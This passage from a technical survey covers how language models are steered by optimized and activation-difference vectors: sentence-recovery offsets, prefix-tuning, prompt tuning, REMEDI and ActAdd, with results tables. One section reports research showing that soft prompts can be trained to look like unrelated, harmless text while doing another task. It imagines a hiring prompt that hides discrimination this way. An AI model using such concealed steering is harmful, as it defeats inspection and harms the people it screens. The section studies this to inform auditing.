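| AAE, 2 × v | 57.5% | 27.4 | 139.8 |
| DAAE, 1 × v | 36.2% | 40.9 | 40.0 |
| DAAE, 1.5 × v | 73.6% | 18.2 | 54.1 |
| DAAE, 2 × v | 91.8% | 7.3 | 61.8 |
| 2017 autoencoder | 81.7% | 12.4 | 38.4 |

The steering vectors performed about as well as these three systems, although the 2017 autoencoder was trained on the sentiment labels and the other two on unlabeled Yelp sentences. They also roughly matched Autobot, an autoencoder built on a frozen language model and introduced in *Sentence Bottleneck Autoencoders from Transformer Language Models* (Montero, Pappas and Smith, 2021). Autobot can work without Yelp text, but its decoder and the part that compresses a sentence into one vector need 100,000 training steps on general text. The steering vectors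 remained competitive with the autoencoders when the number of labeled sentences per class was reduced from 100 to 10.

Accuracy and self-BLEU don't measure fluency. At 57.5% accuracy, AAE has a BLEU score of 27.4, and interpolating between the first two DAAE rows gives a similar score of about 28. But AAE's perplexity is 140, while DAAE's is between 40 and 54. A method can therefore match the autoencoders on both measures in the 2022 comparison and still produce much less fluent sentences.

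Classifier accuracy can also overstate success. In 2017, Shen and colleagues compared their autoencoder with a model by Hu and colleagues, which had higher classifier accuracy (83.5% against 78.4%). But human judges found that the two models did about equally well at reversing the sentiment while keeping the meaning, with 41.0% for Hu's model and 41.5% for the autoencoder. Hu's model often produced a sentence with the right sentiment that had little to do with the original. Subramani and colleagues did not use human judges to evaluate their transfers.

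They list Hu's model and two others, from 2019 and 2020, as clearly outperforming both the steering vectors and the autoencoders. All three trained on the full training set, and the published results come from a different test set, so the size of their lead is uncertain.

### What happens to a sentence as λ rises

Subramani and colleagues follow two sentences through four values of $\lambda$:

| λ | From positive to negative | From negative to positive |
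|---|---|---|
| Input | the taste is excellent! | the desserts were very bland. |
| 0.5 | the taste is excellent! | the desserts were very bland. |
| 1.0 | the taste is excellent! | the desserts were very bland. |
| 1.5 | the taste is bitter and bitter taste is bitter taste is bitter | the desserts were very tasty. |
| 2.0 | the taste is unpleasant. | the desserts were very tasty. |

The appendix adds eight more sentences. At $\lambda = 1$, seven of the ten outputs are still identical to the input, and at $\lambda = 2$ all ten have changed.

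Part of the reason is that greedy decoding picks the word with the highest logit, so a word changes only when another word's logit exceeds its own. Suppose the logit of "bland" is 2.5 higher than that of "tasty", and each unit of $\lambda$ reduces the gap by 2. At $\lambda = 1$, "bland" is still 0.5 higher and the sentence stays the same. At $\lambda = 1.5$, "tasty" is 0.5 higher, so the output switches from "bland" to "tasty".

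It is still surprising that a full step has so little effect. For a negative sentence $z$, with $+$ and $-$ marking the class averages, rearranging the terms at $\lambda = 1$ gives

$$z + (\bar{z}_{+} - \bar{z}_{-}) = \bar{z}_{+} + (z - \bar{z}_{-})$$

The edit replaces the negative average with the positive one and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. This usually doesn't reverse the sentiment, so the class average doesn't determine it alone. The remainder $z - \bar{z}_{-}$, which is specific to the sentence, probably contains much of what makes GPT-2 write "bland". This agrees with the evidence that an optimized vector stores the particular words of its sentence.

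To overcome the remainder, $\lambda$ has to be large enough to risk damaging the rest of the sentence. At $\lambda = 2$, "i highly recommend this place!" became "i was very disappointed.", which has the right sentiment but no longer mentions a place. "The food is fresh and the environment is good." shrank to "the food is bad." At $\lambda = 2.5$, the same sentence became "the food was produced in the past.", which isn't negative. Subramani and colleagues report that high values often cause repeated words and phrases, and that edits from negative to positive were more fluent and accurate than edits in the other direction.

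They also tried the method on 19 tasks from StylePTB, a collection of small rewriting exercises such as making active sentences passive. They used $\lambda = 0.25$ and scored the output with BLEU-1, which counts matching single words and ignores their order. The steering vectors beat a fine-tuned GPT-2 on several tasks, but copying the input can also earn a high BLEU-1 score. One task moves a phrase from the front of a sentence to the back, so an unedited copy has almost exactly the right words and should score close to 1. On that task, the steering vectors scored 0.819 and the fine-tuned GPT-2 scored 0.398. The same $\lambda$ left most of the Yelp examples unchanged, so high scores on such tasks are weak evidence that the method changed any style.

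### Do similar sentences have similar vectors?

The offset vector needs only one consistent direction, from negative to positive. For a broader test, Subramani and colleagues used STS-B, a set of sentence pairs from captions, news and forums that people have rated for similarity of meaning, with 1,379 pairs in the test portion. They optimized a vector for each sentence separately and measured the cosine similarity of each pair of vectors, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. They then used Spearman correlation to compare how the cosines and the human scores ranked the pairs, on a scale where 100 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

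| Source of the sentence vector | Spearman |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, average of final hidden states | 25.92 |
| GloVe, average of word vectors | 42.53 |
| BERT, average | 47.29 |
| Steering vector, layer 7, after attention | 52.04 |
| Steering vector, layer 7, after feedforward | 52.08 |
| Autobot | 58.49 |
| Sentence-BERT | 77.03 |

A correlation of 52 means the vectors reflect meaning to some extent, though they were not optimized for that. The sentence encoder in the last row does much better, but it was tuned on sentence pairs labeled for whether one follows from the other.

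The comparison with GloVe, a fixed table of word vectors, is doubtful. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) reports a score of 58.02 for averaged GloVe vectors on the same test, and Montero and colleagues repeat that figure. By that baseline, averaging word vectors, which ignores word order, beats the steering vectors. Subramani and colleagues also list Autobot, at 58.49, among the methods fine-tuned on labeled sentence pairs, but that is the score of the version without such labels. The version with labels scored 78.59.

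The gap between 25.92 and 52.04 suggests that optimization extracts something GPT-2's ordinary activations lack, although the choice of layer may explain some of the difference. The ordinary activations came from the end of the network, and the optimized vectors came from layer 7, in the middle. Subramani and colleagues chose layer 7 because it scored best on these same test pairs, which also slightly favors the steering vectors. Averaging the ordinary activations at layer 7 would have been a fairer test of the optimizer.

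### Vectors between and beyond known sentences

If nearby vectors have related meanings, points on the line between two sentence vectors should produce sentences with meanings in between. Subramani and colleagues examined mixtures $(1-\lambda)z_1 + \lambda z_2$ for two pairs of Yelp sentences.

In one pair, the first sentence was "all was hot and good." and the second complained that a turkey sandwich was "kinda blah". GPT-2 wrote the first sentence up to $\lambda = 0.3$ and shortened it to "all was good" at 0.4. At 0.7 the output mentioned the turkey sandwich but called it "pretty darn good", and from 0.8 onward it matched the second sentence. The subject changed before the sentiment did, and the text remained grammatical throughout.

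The other pair ran from a sentence about a restaurant called Four Peaks to one about not knowing any better "when you are that young". At 0.3 and 0.4 of the way between them, GPT-2 wrote "four years ago". Subramani and colleagues suggest that the space may encode something about time, which would link "years ago" to "young". A simpler explanation is that the mixture still produced the word "four" but no longer determined what came next, so GPT-2 continued with a common phrase. Two pairs are too few to show which explanation is right.

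The output also stays the same along stretches of both lines. Subramani and colleagues take this as a sign that each sentence is surrounded by a region of vectors that all reproduce it. These regions would also explain why small values of $\lambda$ had no effect on most reviews.

Sampling new vectors was much less successful. Subramani and colleagues took 4,000 vectors of Yelp sentences and computed the mean and variance of each of the 768 numbers in a vector. They then made new vectors by drawing each number independently from a normal distribution with that mean and variance. Of 24 vectors made this way, only 5 produced full sentences. The rest produced single words or fragments, such as "wine", "kitchen" and "nomnomnom". None of the full sentences resembled a restaurant review, and one was a news item about refugees from Iraq and Syria.

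Drawing the numbers independently destroys any relationship between them. If every real sentence vector were either (1, 1) or (−1, −1), independent draws would produce (1, −1) or (−1, 1) half the time, and neither would match a sentence. Subramani and colleagues mention the independence assumption as a possible cause of the failure, along with the poor quality of some web text in GPT-2's training data. The failure shows that matching the mean and variance of each number is not enough to produce a usable vector, but it doesn't show that the space between sentences is empty. AAE and DAAE avoid the problem by training the encoder to produce vectors that follow a chosen distribution, which a user can then sample from.

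### A difference of averages

*Towards Generating Long and Coherent Text with Multi-Level Latent Variable Models* (Shen and colleagues, 2019) had already described the same subtraction of averages, using vectors that a trained encoder produced from Yelp reviews. Adding the difference to the vectors of 1,000 negative reviews produced text that was classified as positive in 83.4% of cases. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues used the same number of sentences per class but replaced the trained encoder with a separate search through a frozen GPT-2 for each sentence.

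The method is slow to use because the search for a new sentence's vector can take 500 forward and 500 backward passes, whereas an encoder needs only one forward pass. Editing 1,000 reviews could take half a million of each, even after the offset vector is ready. Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024), in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, call this impractical for a model that must respond to arbitrary prompts. The evidence is also limited to the smallest GPT-2 and, for sentiment, to sentences of at most 15 words.

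The optimizer plays a narrower part in the offset vector than in sentence recovery. If $\hat{z}(x_i)$ is the vector that the search finds for sentence $x_i$, the average for the target class is

$$\bar{z}_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat{z}(x_i)$$

The labels and the subtraction determine the direction from negative to positive, and the optimizer only produces the points to average. The rest of the formula stays the same if $\hat{z}(x_i)$ is replaced with the model's activations on $x_i$. *Activation Addition* makes this replacement for pairs of prompts, and *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) uses differences between class averages of ordinary activations.

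## Can an optimized vector be reused across many inputs?

PPLM optimizes again for every token, and sentence recovery does so for every sentence. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers found ways to optimize once and reuse the result. Prefix-tuning and prompt tuning train a few vectors for a whole task, such as turning a table of facts into a sentence, and place them in front of every new input. REMEDI trains a function that turns a written description into a vector. All three leave the language model frozen and need no gradients after training.

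### Prefix-tuning

Context can steer a model without changing its weights. For example, putting "Barack" in the context makes "Obama" a much more likely next word. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, looked for a context that would make a model perform an entire task. Written instructions such as "summarize the following table in one sentence" failed on GPT-2 in their early experiments, so they optimized activations to serve as the context.

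Prefix-tuning adds a few extra positions, called a prefix, in front of the input. Each position has a trained key and value in every layer rather than a word, and the real tokens attend to the prefix as they would to earlier text. This adds new entries to the cache, whereas PPLM changes the entries of words that are already there.

In the 345-million-parameter GPT-2, each position takes up 49,152 numbers in the cache. The prefixes for table-to-text tasks had five or ten positions. That is about 250,000 or 500,000 numbers, roughly 0.1% of the model's size.

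The optimizer looks for the prefix $P$ that makes the correct outputs most probable across a whole training set of inputs $x$ and outputs $y$:

$$\max_{P} \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid P, x, y_{<t})$$

Sentence recovery maximizes the same kind of sum for a single sentence, so its vector can store that sentence. A prefix has to work for thousands of different outputs and can't store them all, so the model has to take the content from the input. For example, given "name: Starbucks | type: coffee shop", it should write "Starbucks serves coffee."

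The attention formula shows what the prefix does inside a layer. Suppose the token at position $i$ gives the prefix a share $s_i$ of its attention, and $v_P$ is the prefix's value (or the weighted average of its values, if it has several positions). The output of one attention comparison becomes

$$\text{output}_i = (1 - s_i)\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j + s_i\, v_P$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ are the attention weights without the prefix. If a number in the output would have been 1, the prefix's value is 5 and its share is 0.2, the result is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8. In effect, the prefix adds a vector to the activations, and the strength of the addition depends on how well each token's query matches the prefix's keys. An ordinary steering vector has the same strength wherever it is added.

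Optimizing the prefix directly was unstable, so Li and Liang trained a smaller table of numbers and a feedforward network that expands it into the prefix. After training, they kept only the resulting prefix. In *Revisiting Prefix-tuning*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) argue that producing the prefix this way helps because it gives the keys and values a shared structure, which reduces how much training data is needed.

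Training the prefix on WebNLG's 22,000 examples took five passes through the data and about an hour. Those passes processed 110,000 examples forward and backward, about as many as recovering 220 sentences would require at 500 steps each. Afterward, the prefix works for any number of new tables and barely slows the model down.

Li and Liang compared prefix-tuning with full fine-tuning on three table-to-text datasets. The scores are BLEU against descriptions written by people:

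| Test set | Fine-tuning, 345M | Prefix, 345M | Fine-tuning, 774M | Prefix, 774M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2E (restaurants) | 68.2 | 69.7 | 68.5 | 70.3 |
| WebNLG, topics seen in training | 64.2 | 62.9 | 65.3 | 63.4 |
| WebNLG, new topics | 27.7 | 45.6 | 43.1 | 47.7 |
| DART (many topics) | 46.2 | 46.4 | 47.0 | 46.7 |

Training a prefix with a thousandth as many parameters gave about the same quality as fine-tuning, except on new topics, where the prefix did much better. Li and Liang suggest that leaving the weights unchanged preserves what the model learned in pretraining, but they call the reason an open question. With the larger GPT-2, the prefix's advantage on new topics shrank from 18 points to less than 5, so it may have had more to do with a poor fine-tuning result on the smaller model.

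With only 50 to 500 training examples, prefix-tuning beat fine-tuning by an average of 2.9 BLEU. It did worse than fine-tuning at summarizing news articles with BART, a task with more training data and much longer inputs. Fine-tuning scored 37.25 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary. Prefix-tuning scored 35.05 when it trained 0.1% as many parameters as fine-tuning, and 36.05 when it trained 2% as many.

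These tasks differ from PPLM's. Li and Liang point out that PPLM isn't straightforward to use when the output has to convey particular facts, but they didn't test prefixes on sentiment or topic. Later researchers trained prefixes for such attributes and joined several to control more than one attribute at once. *LiFi* (2024), which presents a competing method, describes prefix methods as efficient but too weak at controlling the output.

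### Prompt tuning and the effect of model size

In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) train vectors only at the input. Their soft prompt is a short sequence of trained embeddings placed before those of the real words, and the frozen model computes everything above that layer. In the largest model they used, each embedding has 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of 100 embeddings has 409,600 numbers, equal to 0.004% of the model's parameter count.

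Li and Liang had tried training input embeddings for GPT-2 and found the method too weak. With ten trained embeddings, the BLEU score on the restaurant data fell from 69.7 to 62.2, and twenty did no better. In the sentence-recovery experiments, too, the input was a poor place to control GPT-2.

Lester and colleagues tested prompt tuning on five sizes of T5, Google's encoder-decoder transformer, from 77 million to 11 billion parameters. They trained a separate prompt for each of the eight English comprehension tasks in SuperGLUE. Fine-tuning did better on the smaller models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew, and prompt tuning matched fine-tuning at 11 billion parameters.

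The largest model also gave strong results with a prompt of just one embedding, while most sizes needed more than one to do well. Starting the prompt from random numbers instead of the embeddings of real words hurt the smaller models but made no difference to the largest.

Model size may not fully explain why input vectors worked here and failed on GPT-2. Most SuperGLUE tasks ask for a short label, such as "true" or "false", whereas Li and Liang's model had to write whole sentences. Lester and colleagues also prepared T5 for prompting by training all of its weights for another 100,000 steps to continue text normally, because it had originally learned to fill in gaps. They did this once for each model size and used the resulting frozen model for every task, but the smaller models depended on this extra training.

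Some evidence suggests that soft prompts, like prefixes, handle unfamiliar inputs better than fine-tuning does. Lester and colleagues trained on questions about Wikipedia articles and tested on six other question sets. On questions from school textbooks, prompt tuning scored 66.8 and fine-tuning 54.3. On the other five sets, the two methods differed by less than two points, with prompt tuning ahead on three and behind on two.

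A prompt that matches fine-tuning on these tasks may not match it on others. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat a pretrained network as a Bayesian predictor, which starts with expectations from its training data and updates them as it reads. A prompt steers the network by acting as evidence about the task. They conclude that prompting has fundamental limits, some of which can be overcome only by changing the weights. The theory applies less directly to soft prompts, which need not correspond to any text the model could have read.

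Another open question is how much of the task a trained prefix learns by itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used prefixes to test what information GPT-2 contains. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the prefix did barely better than always giving the most common answer. This suggests that for those tasks the prefix relied mostly on what the trained model had learned, although it evidently learned the most common answer from its own training data.

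### REMEDI: from a description to a vector

A prefix or soft prompt is fixed once training ends, so a new task needs a new one. *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (Hernandez, Li and Andreas, 2023) introduced REMEDI, which trains a function that can produce vectors for facts outside its training data. REMEDI changes what a model represents about one entity (a person, place or thing).

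Suppose a user wants GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to treat London Bridge as being in Arizona, where there is in fact another bridge of that name. GPT-J first reads a sentence saying so, and REMEDI averages its activations over the words after the bridge's name to get a vector $h_{\text{attr}}$. A trained matrix $W$ and a trained vector $b$ convert this average into an edit, which REMEDI adds to the activation $h_{\text{entity}}$ at the last token of "London Bridge" in a new prompt:

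$$z = h_{\text{entity}} + W h_{\text{attr}} + b$$

The new activation $z$ replaces the old one in a single layer. GPT-J continued "To cross London Bridge, one should travel to" with "the south bank" before the edit and "Arizona" after it.

The optimizer trains only $W$ and $b$, using 5,000 examples. Each consists of a prompt about an entity, a new attribute and the word that should follow if the attribute were true. The loss has three terms:

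$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{new word}) + \lambda_1 \log p(\text{old word}) + \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}(\tilde{p}_i \,\|\, p_i)$$

The first term falls as the new word becomes more probable, for example from 4.6 to 0.7 when the probability of "Arizona" rises from 0.01 to 0.5. The second penalizes the edit if the old answer, such as "London", stays probable. The third compares the model's predictions with the edit, $\tilde{p}_i$, and without it, $p_i$, at the tokens between the entity and the answer. It keeps the edited model from predicting "Arizona" everywhere.

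Hernandez and colleagues trained the edit through the model's output, which requires a backward pass through the model for every training example. They chose this over training a classifier to recognize the attribute in the activations and using its weights as the edit, because a model may represent information that has no influence on its output.

REMEDI's edit made the new answer more probable than the old one in 98.2% of 5,000 held-out examples of false facts, such as that the soccer player Megan Rapinoe plays tennis. Stating the new fact in the prompt did so in 80.2%. For attributes that had not appeared in training, REMEDI still succeeded 95.5% of the time, so $W$ had learned more than a list of attributes.

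The edits often changed more than the intended fact. When Hernandez and colleagues made the mathematician Leonhard Euler work in opera, GPT-J also described him as born in Venice. An edit that moved Wiener schnitzel to Japan made the model describe it as an anime series. On a measure of how similar the model's descriptions of an entity remained after an edit, REMEDI scored 24.8 and the written prompt scored 40.5. Hernandez and colleagues attribute these unintended changes to the many associations of the original fact. The second term of the loss may contribute, because it pushes down the old word's logit just as strongly after the word becomes improbable.

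In another test, GPT-J was given a sentence from someone's biography and had to choose the person's occupation from 28 options. It was right 55% of the time with the text alone and 71% with the text and REMEDI's edit. The edit used only information from that sentence, so GPT-J had evidently failed to use much of that information on its own. With the edit alone, it was right 66% of the time.

The later Llama-2-13b made better use of the text, scoring 71% without the edit and 72% with it. On false facts, however, REMEDI still outperformed written prompts (98% against 84%). Hernandez and colleagues add that most of their test prompts worked on GPT-4 without any edit. The biography results therefore reflect the weaknesses of GPT-J more than a lasting advantage of vectors over text.

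### Can anyone read a soft prompt?

A soft prompt's vectors sit where word vectors would normally be, so they can be compared with the vectors of real words. Lester and colleagues found that the words nearest each trained vector formed groups of related words, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally". Prompts trained on a set of yes-or-no questions, a fifth of them about nature and science, often lay near "science" and "technology". The possible answers also tended to appear among the nearest words, but these words made little sense when read in order.

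Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that such readings can be completely misleading. They trained soft prompts to do one task while staying close to the embeddings of an unrelated text. If $\ell(P)$ is the usual training loss for a prompt of $L$ vectors and $E_{w_i}$ is the embedding of the text's $i$-th word, they minimized

$$\ell(P) + \frac{\gamma}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \lVert P_i - E_{w_i} \rVert^2$$

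With $\gamma = 0$ this is ordinary prompt tuning, and a large $\gamma$ forces the prompt to match the text. Khashabi and colleagues mostly used $\gamma = 0.01$. Using five classification tasks and 62 unrelated texts, they started each prompt at the embeddings of its text and trained it with the 774-million-parameter GPT-2.

For four of the five tasks, the nearest words overlapped with the chosen text by at least 94% on average, and accuracy fell by no more than about 2% compared with unrestricted prompts of the same length. On movie reviews, for example, it fell from 92.4% to 91.9%. One prompt got the model to judge the sentiment of reviews even though its nearest words were a piece of computer code. The remaining task, sorting questions by the type of answer they need, had an overlap of 86%.

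Prompts held close to a correct description of their task lost about 1.5% of their accuracy on average, as did prompts held close to irrelevant text. The loss from irrelevant text shrank with model size, from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest.

This is possible because a whole region of vectors shares the same nearest word. If one word's embedding were at 0 on a line and the next at 10, every number below 5 would be closest to the first word. But the model receives the exact number, and its many layers can turn a small difference into a large change in output.

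Khashabi and colleagues set out to produce misleading prompts, so their results don't show that ordinary training does the same. Some of their examples kept a trace of the task. In a prompt for grading sentiment, "passive sheep" had become "terrible sheep", and accuracy was slightly higher than for the prompt that matched its text exactly. A prompt's nearest words can therefore hint at what it does, but they can't establish it. Someone selling a soft prompt for ranking job applicants could show customers harmless nearest words while the prompt discriminated against a minority.

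The experiments cover only vectors at the input. Prefixes and steering vectors in later layers have no obvious nearest words, but the underlying problem also applies to them. Optimization selects a vector only for its effect on the output, and very different vectors can have the same effect. Determining what an optimized vector does requires running the model with it on varied inputs.

After 2023, researchers also trained reusable steering vectors for general behaviors. The methods described so far compare as follows:

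| Method | What is optimized | How often | From what data | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | An edit to the key-value cache | For every token | A word list, or a classifier trained on labeled text | Keys and values of earlier tokens, in every layer |
| Sentence recovery | One vector | For every sentence | The sentence itself | Usually one injection layer |
| Prefix-tuning | Keys and values for a few invented positions | Once per task | Pairs of inputs and outputs | Before the input, in every layer |
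| Prompt tuning | A sequence of embeddings | Once per task | Pairs of inputs and outputs | Before the input, at the embeddings only |
| REMEDI | A matrix and a vector that turn descriptions into edits | Once per type of edit | Prompts with an entity, an attribute and a target word | The last token of the entity's name, in one layer |

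## How do activation differences steer a model without optimization?

In May 2023, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues showed in an online post that a single subtraction can produce a useful steering vector. They ran GPT-2-XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, on the words "Love" and "Hate" separately and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. They then added five times the difference to the model's activations as it processed "I hate you because". The model continued with "you're a wonderful person"; without the addition, it had written "you're a coward". The paper that followed, *Activation Addition*, originally subtitled *Steering Language Models Without Optimization*, calls the method ActAdd.

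Earlier work had also computed steering vectors by subtraction. In 2016, Tom White made generated faces smile with a "smile vector", the average code of smiling faces minus the average code of other faces. Turner's group later made a maze-solving network ignore its cheese by subtracting a "cheese vector", the network's activations on a maze with cheese minus its activations on the same maze without cheese. The offset vectors of 2022 were also computed by subtraction, for GPT-2, but the vectors being subtracted had been found by optimization.

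### From two prompts to a steering vector

ActAdd has five steps:

1. The user picks two prompts, $p_+$ with the wanted property and $p_-$ with its opposite or with nothing but spaces. Extra spaces make the shorter prompt as long as the other.
2. The model reads each prompt in one forward pass. A program records the residual stream at every position just before the injection layer $l$.
3. The program subtracts the second recording from the first, position by position.
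4. It multiplies the result by a strength $c$, typically between 3 and 15.
5. The model reads the user's real prompt, $p^*$. Just before layer $l$, the program adds the scaled difference to the first few positions, and the forward pass then continues normally.

If $h_i^l(p)$ is the residual stream at position $i$ before layer $l$ on prompt $p$, the edit is

$$h_i^l(p^*) \leftarrow h_i^l(p^*) + c\left[h_i^l(p_+) - h_i^l(p_-)\right]$$

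for every position $i$ that the two prompts cover. An ActAdd "vector" is therefore really a short row of vectors, one per token.

Turner and colleagues explain the addition with an imaginary GPT-2 whose residual stream has one number per position instead of 1,600. The real prompt is "I love dogs", the steering prompt is "wedding", and GPT-2 puts a start token before each. These are the values just before layer 6:

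| | Start token | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I love dogs" | −10 | 20 | 35 | 5 |
| "wedding" | −10 | 36 | | |
| Sum, at strength 1 | −20 | 56 | 35 | 5 |

At strength 2, the program would add −20 and 72 instead of −10 and 36. This version doesn't subtract a second prompt's activations. Subtracting those of a blank prompt would leave the start token unchanged, because its activation doesn't depend on later tokens. It would be −10 in both prompts, so the difference would be zero.

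In the "Love" minus "Hate" example, GPT-2 splits "Hate" into two tokens, so "Love" needs a space after it. The edit before layer 6 then lines up as follows:

| Position | Real prompt | Added 5 times | Subtracted 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start token | start token | start token |
| 1 | I | Love | H |
| 2 | hate | space | ate |
| 3 | you | | |
| 4 | because | | |

The program doesn't directly change the residual stream at "because", where GPT-2 predicts the next word, so its edit affects that prediction only through the key-value cache, as PPLM's does.

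Turner and colleagues also tried adding a wedding vector in the middle or at the end of the prompt "I went up to my friend and said". The number of wedding words per completion rose from 0.70 at the front to 0.81 in the middle and 0.87 at the end, but with the vector at the end, the completions became ungrammatical. The most probable next words then included "party", "ceremony" and "dress", which make sense after "wedding" but not after "said". The activations at a token evidently contain information that GPT-2 uses to predict the next word, and a vector added at the last position transfers this information too.

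### Why subtract a second prompt?

The "Love" vector works poorly when unpaired. *Activation Addition* reports a failure in which it led GPT-2 to continue "I hate you because" with "you're a jerk".

An activation presumably contains much more than the property the user has in mind, such as the fact that the text has only just begun. Suppose one number in the residual stream represents everything short prompts have in common and another represents affection. "Love" might give (50, 3) and "Hate" (50, −3). Adding five times "Love" shifts the stream by (250, 15), which is mostly irrelevant. Adding five times the difference, "Love" minus "Hate", shifts it by (0, 30), which removes the irrelevant part and doubles the shift towards affection.

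The second prompt doesn't have to be the opposite of the first. Turner and colleagues found that subtracting plain spaces also helps, but subtracting an end-of-text token works badly. The two prompts can even share a topic. Subtracting "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from "I talk about weddings constantly" produced a vector that made the model bring up weddings.

### Is the vector just an extra word?

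To test whether adding the activations of "wedding" does more than add the word to the prompt, one can leave out the early layers' processing. The activation difference between "Anger" and "Calm", added before layer 20 at strength 10, made GPT-2 abusive. When Turner and colleagues instead added the difference between the two words' embeddings before layer 20, the completions were hardly angrier than usual. A difference recorded before layer 2 had a clear but unreliable effect. Most of the vector's effect must therefore come from GPT-2's processing of the words.

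They also compared a "weddings" vector with actually putting the word "weddings" in front of the text. The test texts were essays that GPT-4 had written about the wedding and shipping industries, and a ratio below 1 means that the change made the text more predictable to GPT-2:

| | Vector | Extra word |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity ratio, wedding sentences | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Perplexity ratio, other sentences | 0.994 | 1.132 |

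ActAdd and the extra word in the prompt both made GPT-2 better at predicting text about weddings, but only the extra word made it worse at predicting other text. The two methods therefore differ, but this doesn't show that ActAdd is better than prompting in general. As Turner and colleagues say, nobody trying to get text about weddings would write a prompt that way.

The vectors are surprisingly large. Before layer 20, the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector is about as long as the activations it is added to, so at strength 10 it makes up roughly ten elevenths of the sum. To test whether any vector of the same length would change the output, Turner and colleagues added random vectors as long as the anger vector at strength 1. The text looked much the same as before, although the random vectors shifted the next-word probabilities more than the anger vector did. The anger vector's effect must therefore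 depend on its direction as well as its size.

### How well ActAdd worked

Turner and colleagues subtracted GPT-2-XL's activations for a space from those for "weddings" and added the difference, at strength 1, to the prompt "I went up to my friend and said". For each of the model's 48 layers, they generated 200 completions of 40 tokens and counted how many contained at least one of nine words such as "bride" and "married". The share rose from about 2% without steering to more than 90% with the vector added before layer 6, and the effect declined at later layers.

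That number depends on the details of the setup. The earlier test of positions used the same prompt, layer and strength, but with "wedding" instead of "weddings". When steering was applied at the front, completions averaged 0.70 wedding words each, so at most 70% of them contained one. Turner and colleagues had also chosen the prompt because it gives GPT-2 an opportunity to mention a wedding.

Adding the vector at the layer with the strongest effect did more harm to unrelated text than adding it at some other layers. In the test with the GPT-4 essays, adding the vector before layer 9 or earlier made sentences about shipping noticeably harder for GPT-2 to predict. Adding it between layers 10 and 17 made sentences about weddings easier to predict without affecting the others. At layer 16, strengths above 3 began to hurt the model's predictions, and Turner and colleagues concede that some of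 their demonstrations, which used strengths up to 15, probably made the model less capable.

Within the safe range, the vector is well targeted. A single word in the steering prompt was enough to change the probabilities of several related words. On ordinary web text, the vector made "bride" about five times as probable on average and "wedding" nearly three times. After "I'm excited because I'm going to a", it raised the probability of "wedding" more than tenfold and that of the first part of "bridal" by a similar factor, and it made "game" and "movie" less probable.

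To check for side effects, *Activation Addition* uses ConceptNet, a set of general-knowledge statements with the last word missing. For example, GPT-2 has to complete "A salad spinner is used to remove" with "water". Over 29,774 sentences, the wedding vector made almost no difference to how often the right word was among the model's top guesses. This is good evidence that the vector leaves simple recall intact, but the test covers only one vector and one-word answers, so it gives little evidence about stronger vectors or longer text.

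The later experiments moved to newer models and to tasks on which other methods had published results. All used the "Love" minus "Hate" vector or its reverse. For OPT, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, the results were:

| Task | Unsteered OPT | With ActAdd |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.134 | 0.112 |
| Turning negative text positive (success) | 0.445 | 0.564 |
| Turning positive text negative (success) | 0.175 | 0.432 |

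The drop in toxicity is statistically significant but small, about a sixth. The gain on negative text is 12 percentage points. (An appendix to the paper gives 21, which doesn't match the paper's table.) The larger gain, on positive text, came with an increase in the perplexity of the continuations, from 8.95 to 24.2 as measured with another language model. Some increase is unavoidable, since a passage that suddenly changes its mood is less predictable, but nearly tripling the perplexity suggests that the writing also got worse. On Llama-3-8B, toxicity fell by only 5%, and success on negative text rose by 25 points.

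*Activation Addition* takes its scores for other methods from papers that sampled text with different settings. Sampling affects both toxicity and fluency, so the unsteered model is the only fair baseline in its tables.

### Where a single pair fails

Turner and colleagues report that most of their examples are the best of three completions. The "Love" example that opens the post is the best of 30, because they wanted a striking change without profanity. They also report that after about an hour of trying, they had found no vector that made GPT-2 write in French. "Je m'appelle" minus "My name is" produced English text about an animal called an "appelle". A vector meant to make the model shout after every mention of a goose only garbled its sentences.

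Small changes to the prompts could determine whether a vector worked. "Anger" minus "Calm" worked, but the same words in lower case had little effect, even though that vector was just as long. Slight rewordings of a pair that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome also worked much less well. "Anger" minus "Calm" still gave readable text at strength 2,000, while a pair of wedding sentences ruined the output at 100. Turner and colleagues couldn't explain the difference.

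The user therefore has to search by hand for the prompts, the layer and the strength. Most of the published prompt pairs took minutes to find, and settings that work for one vector often work for similar vectors on the same model. They work less well on other models. When Turner and colleagues reused five GPT-2 examples on Llama-13B with the same layers and strengths, the vectors for praise and love still worked, but those for anger, the Eiffel Tower and avoiding talk of injuries failed.

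A vector made from a single pair of prompts can also capture something unintended. Turner and colleagues subtracted the activations for a space from those for "worst" and tested the resulting vector on Yelp reviews of a Las Vegas buffet. As they had hoped, negative reviews became more predictable to GPT-2 than positive ones. But at most layers the vector made *all* the reviews more predictable. It probably pointed towards reviews in general as well as bad ones, and one pair of prompts can't separate the two.

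### Averaging over hundreds of pairs

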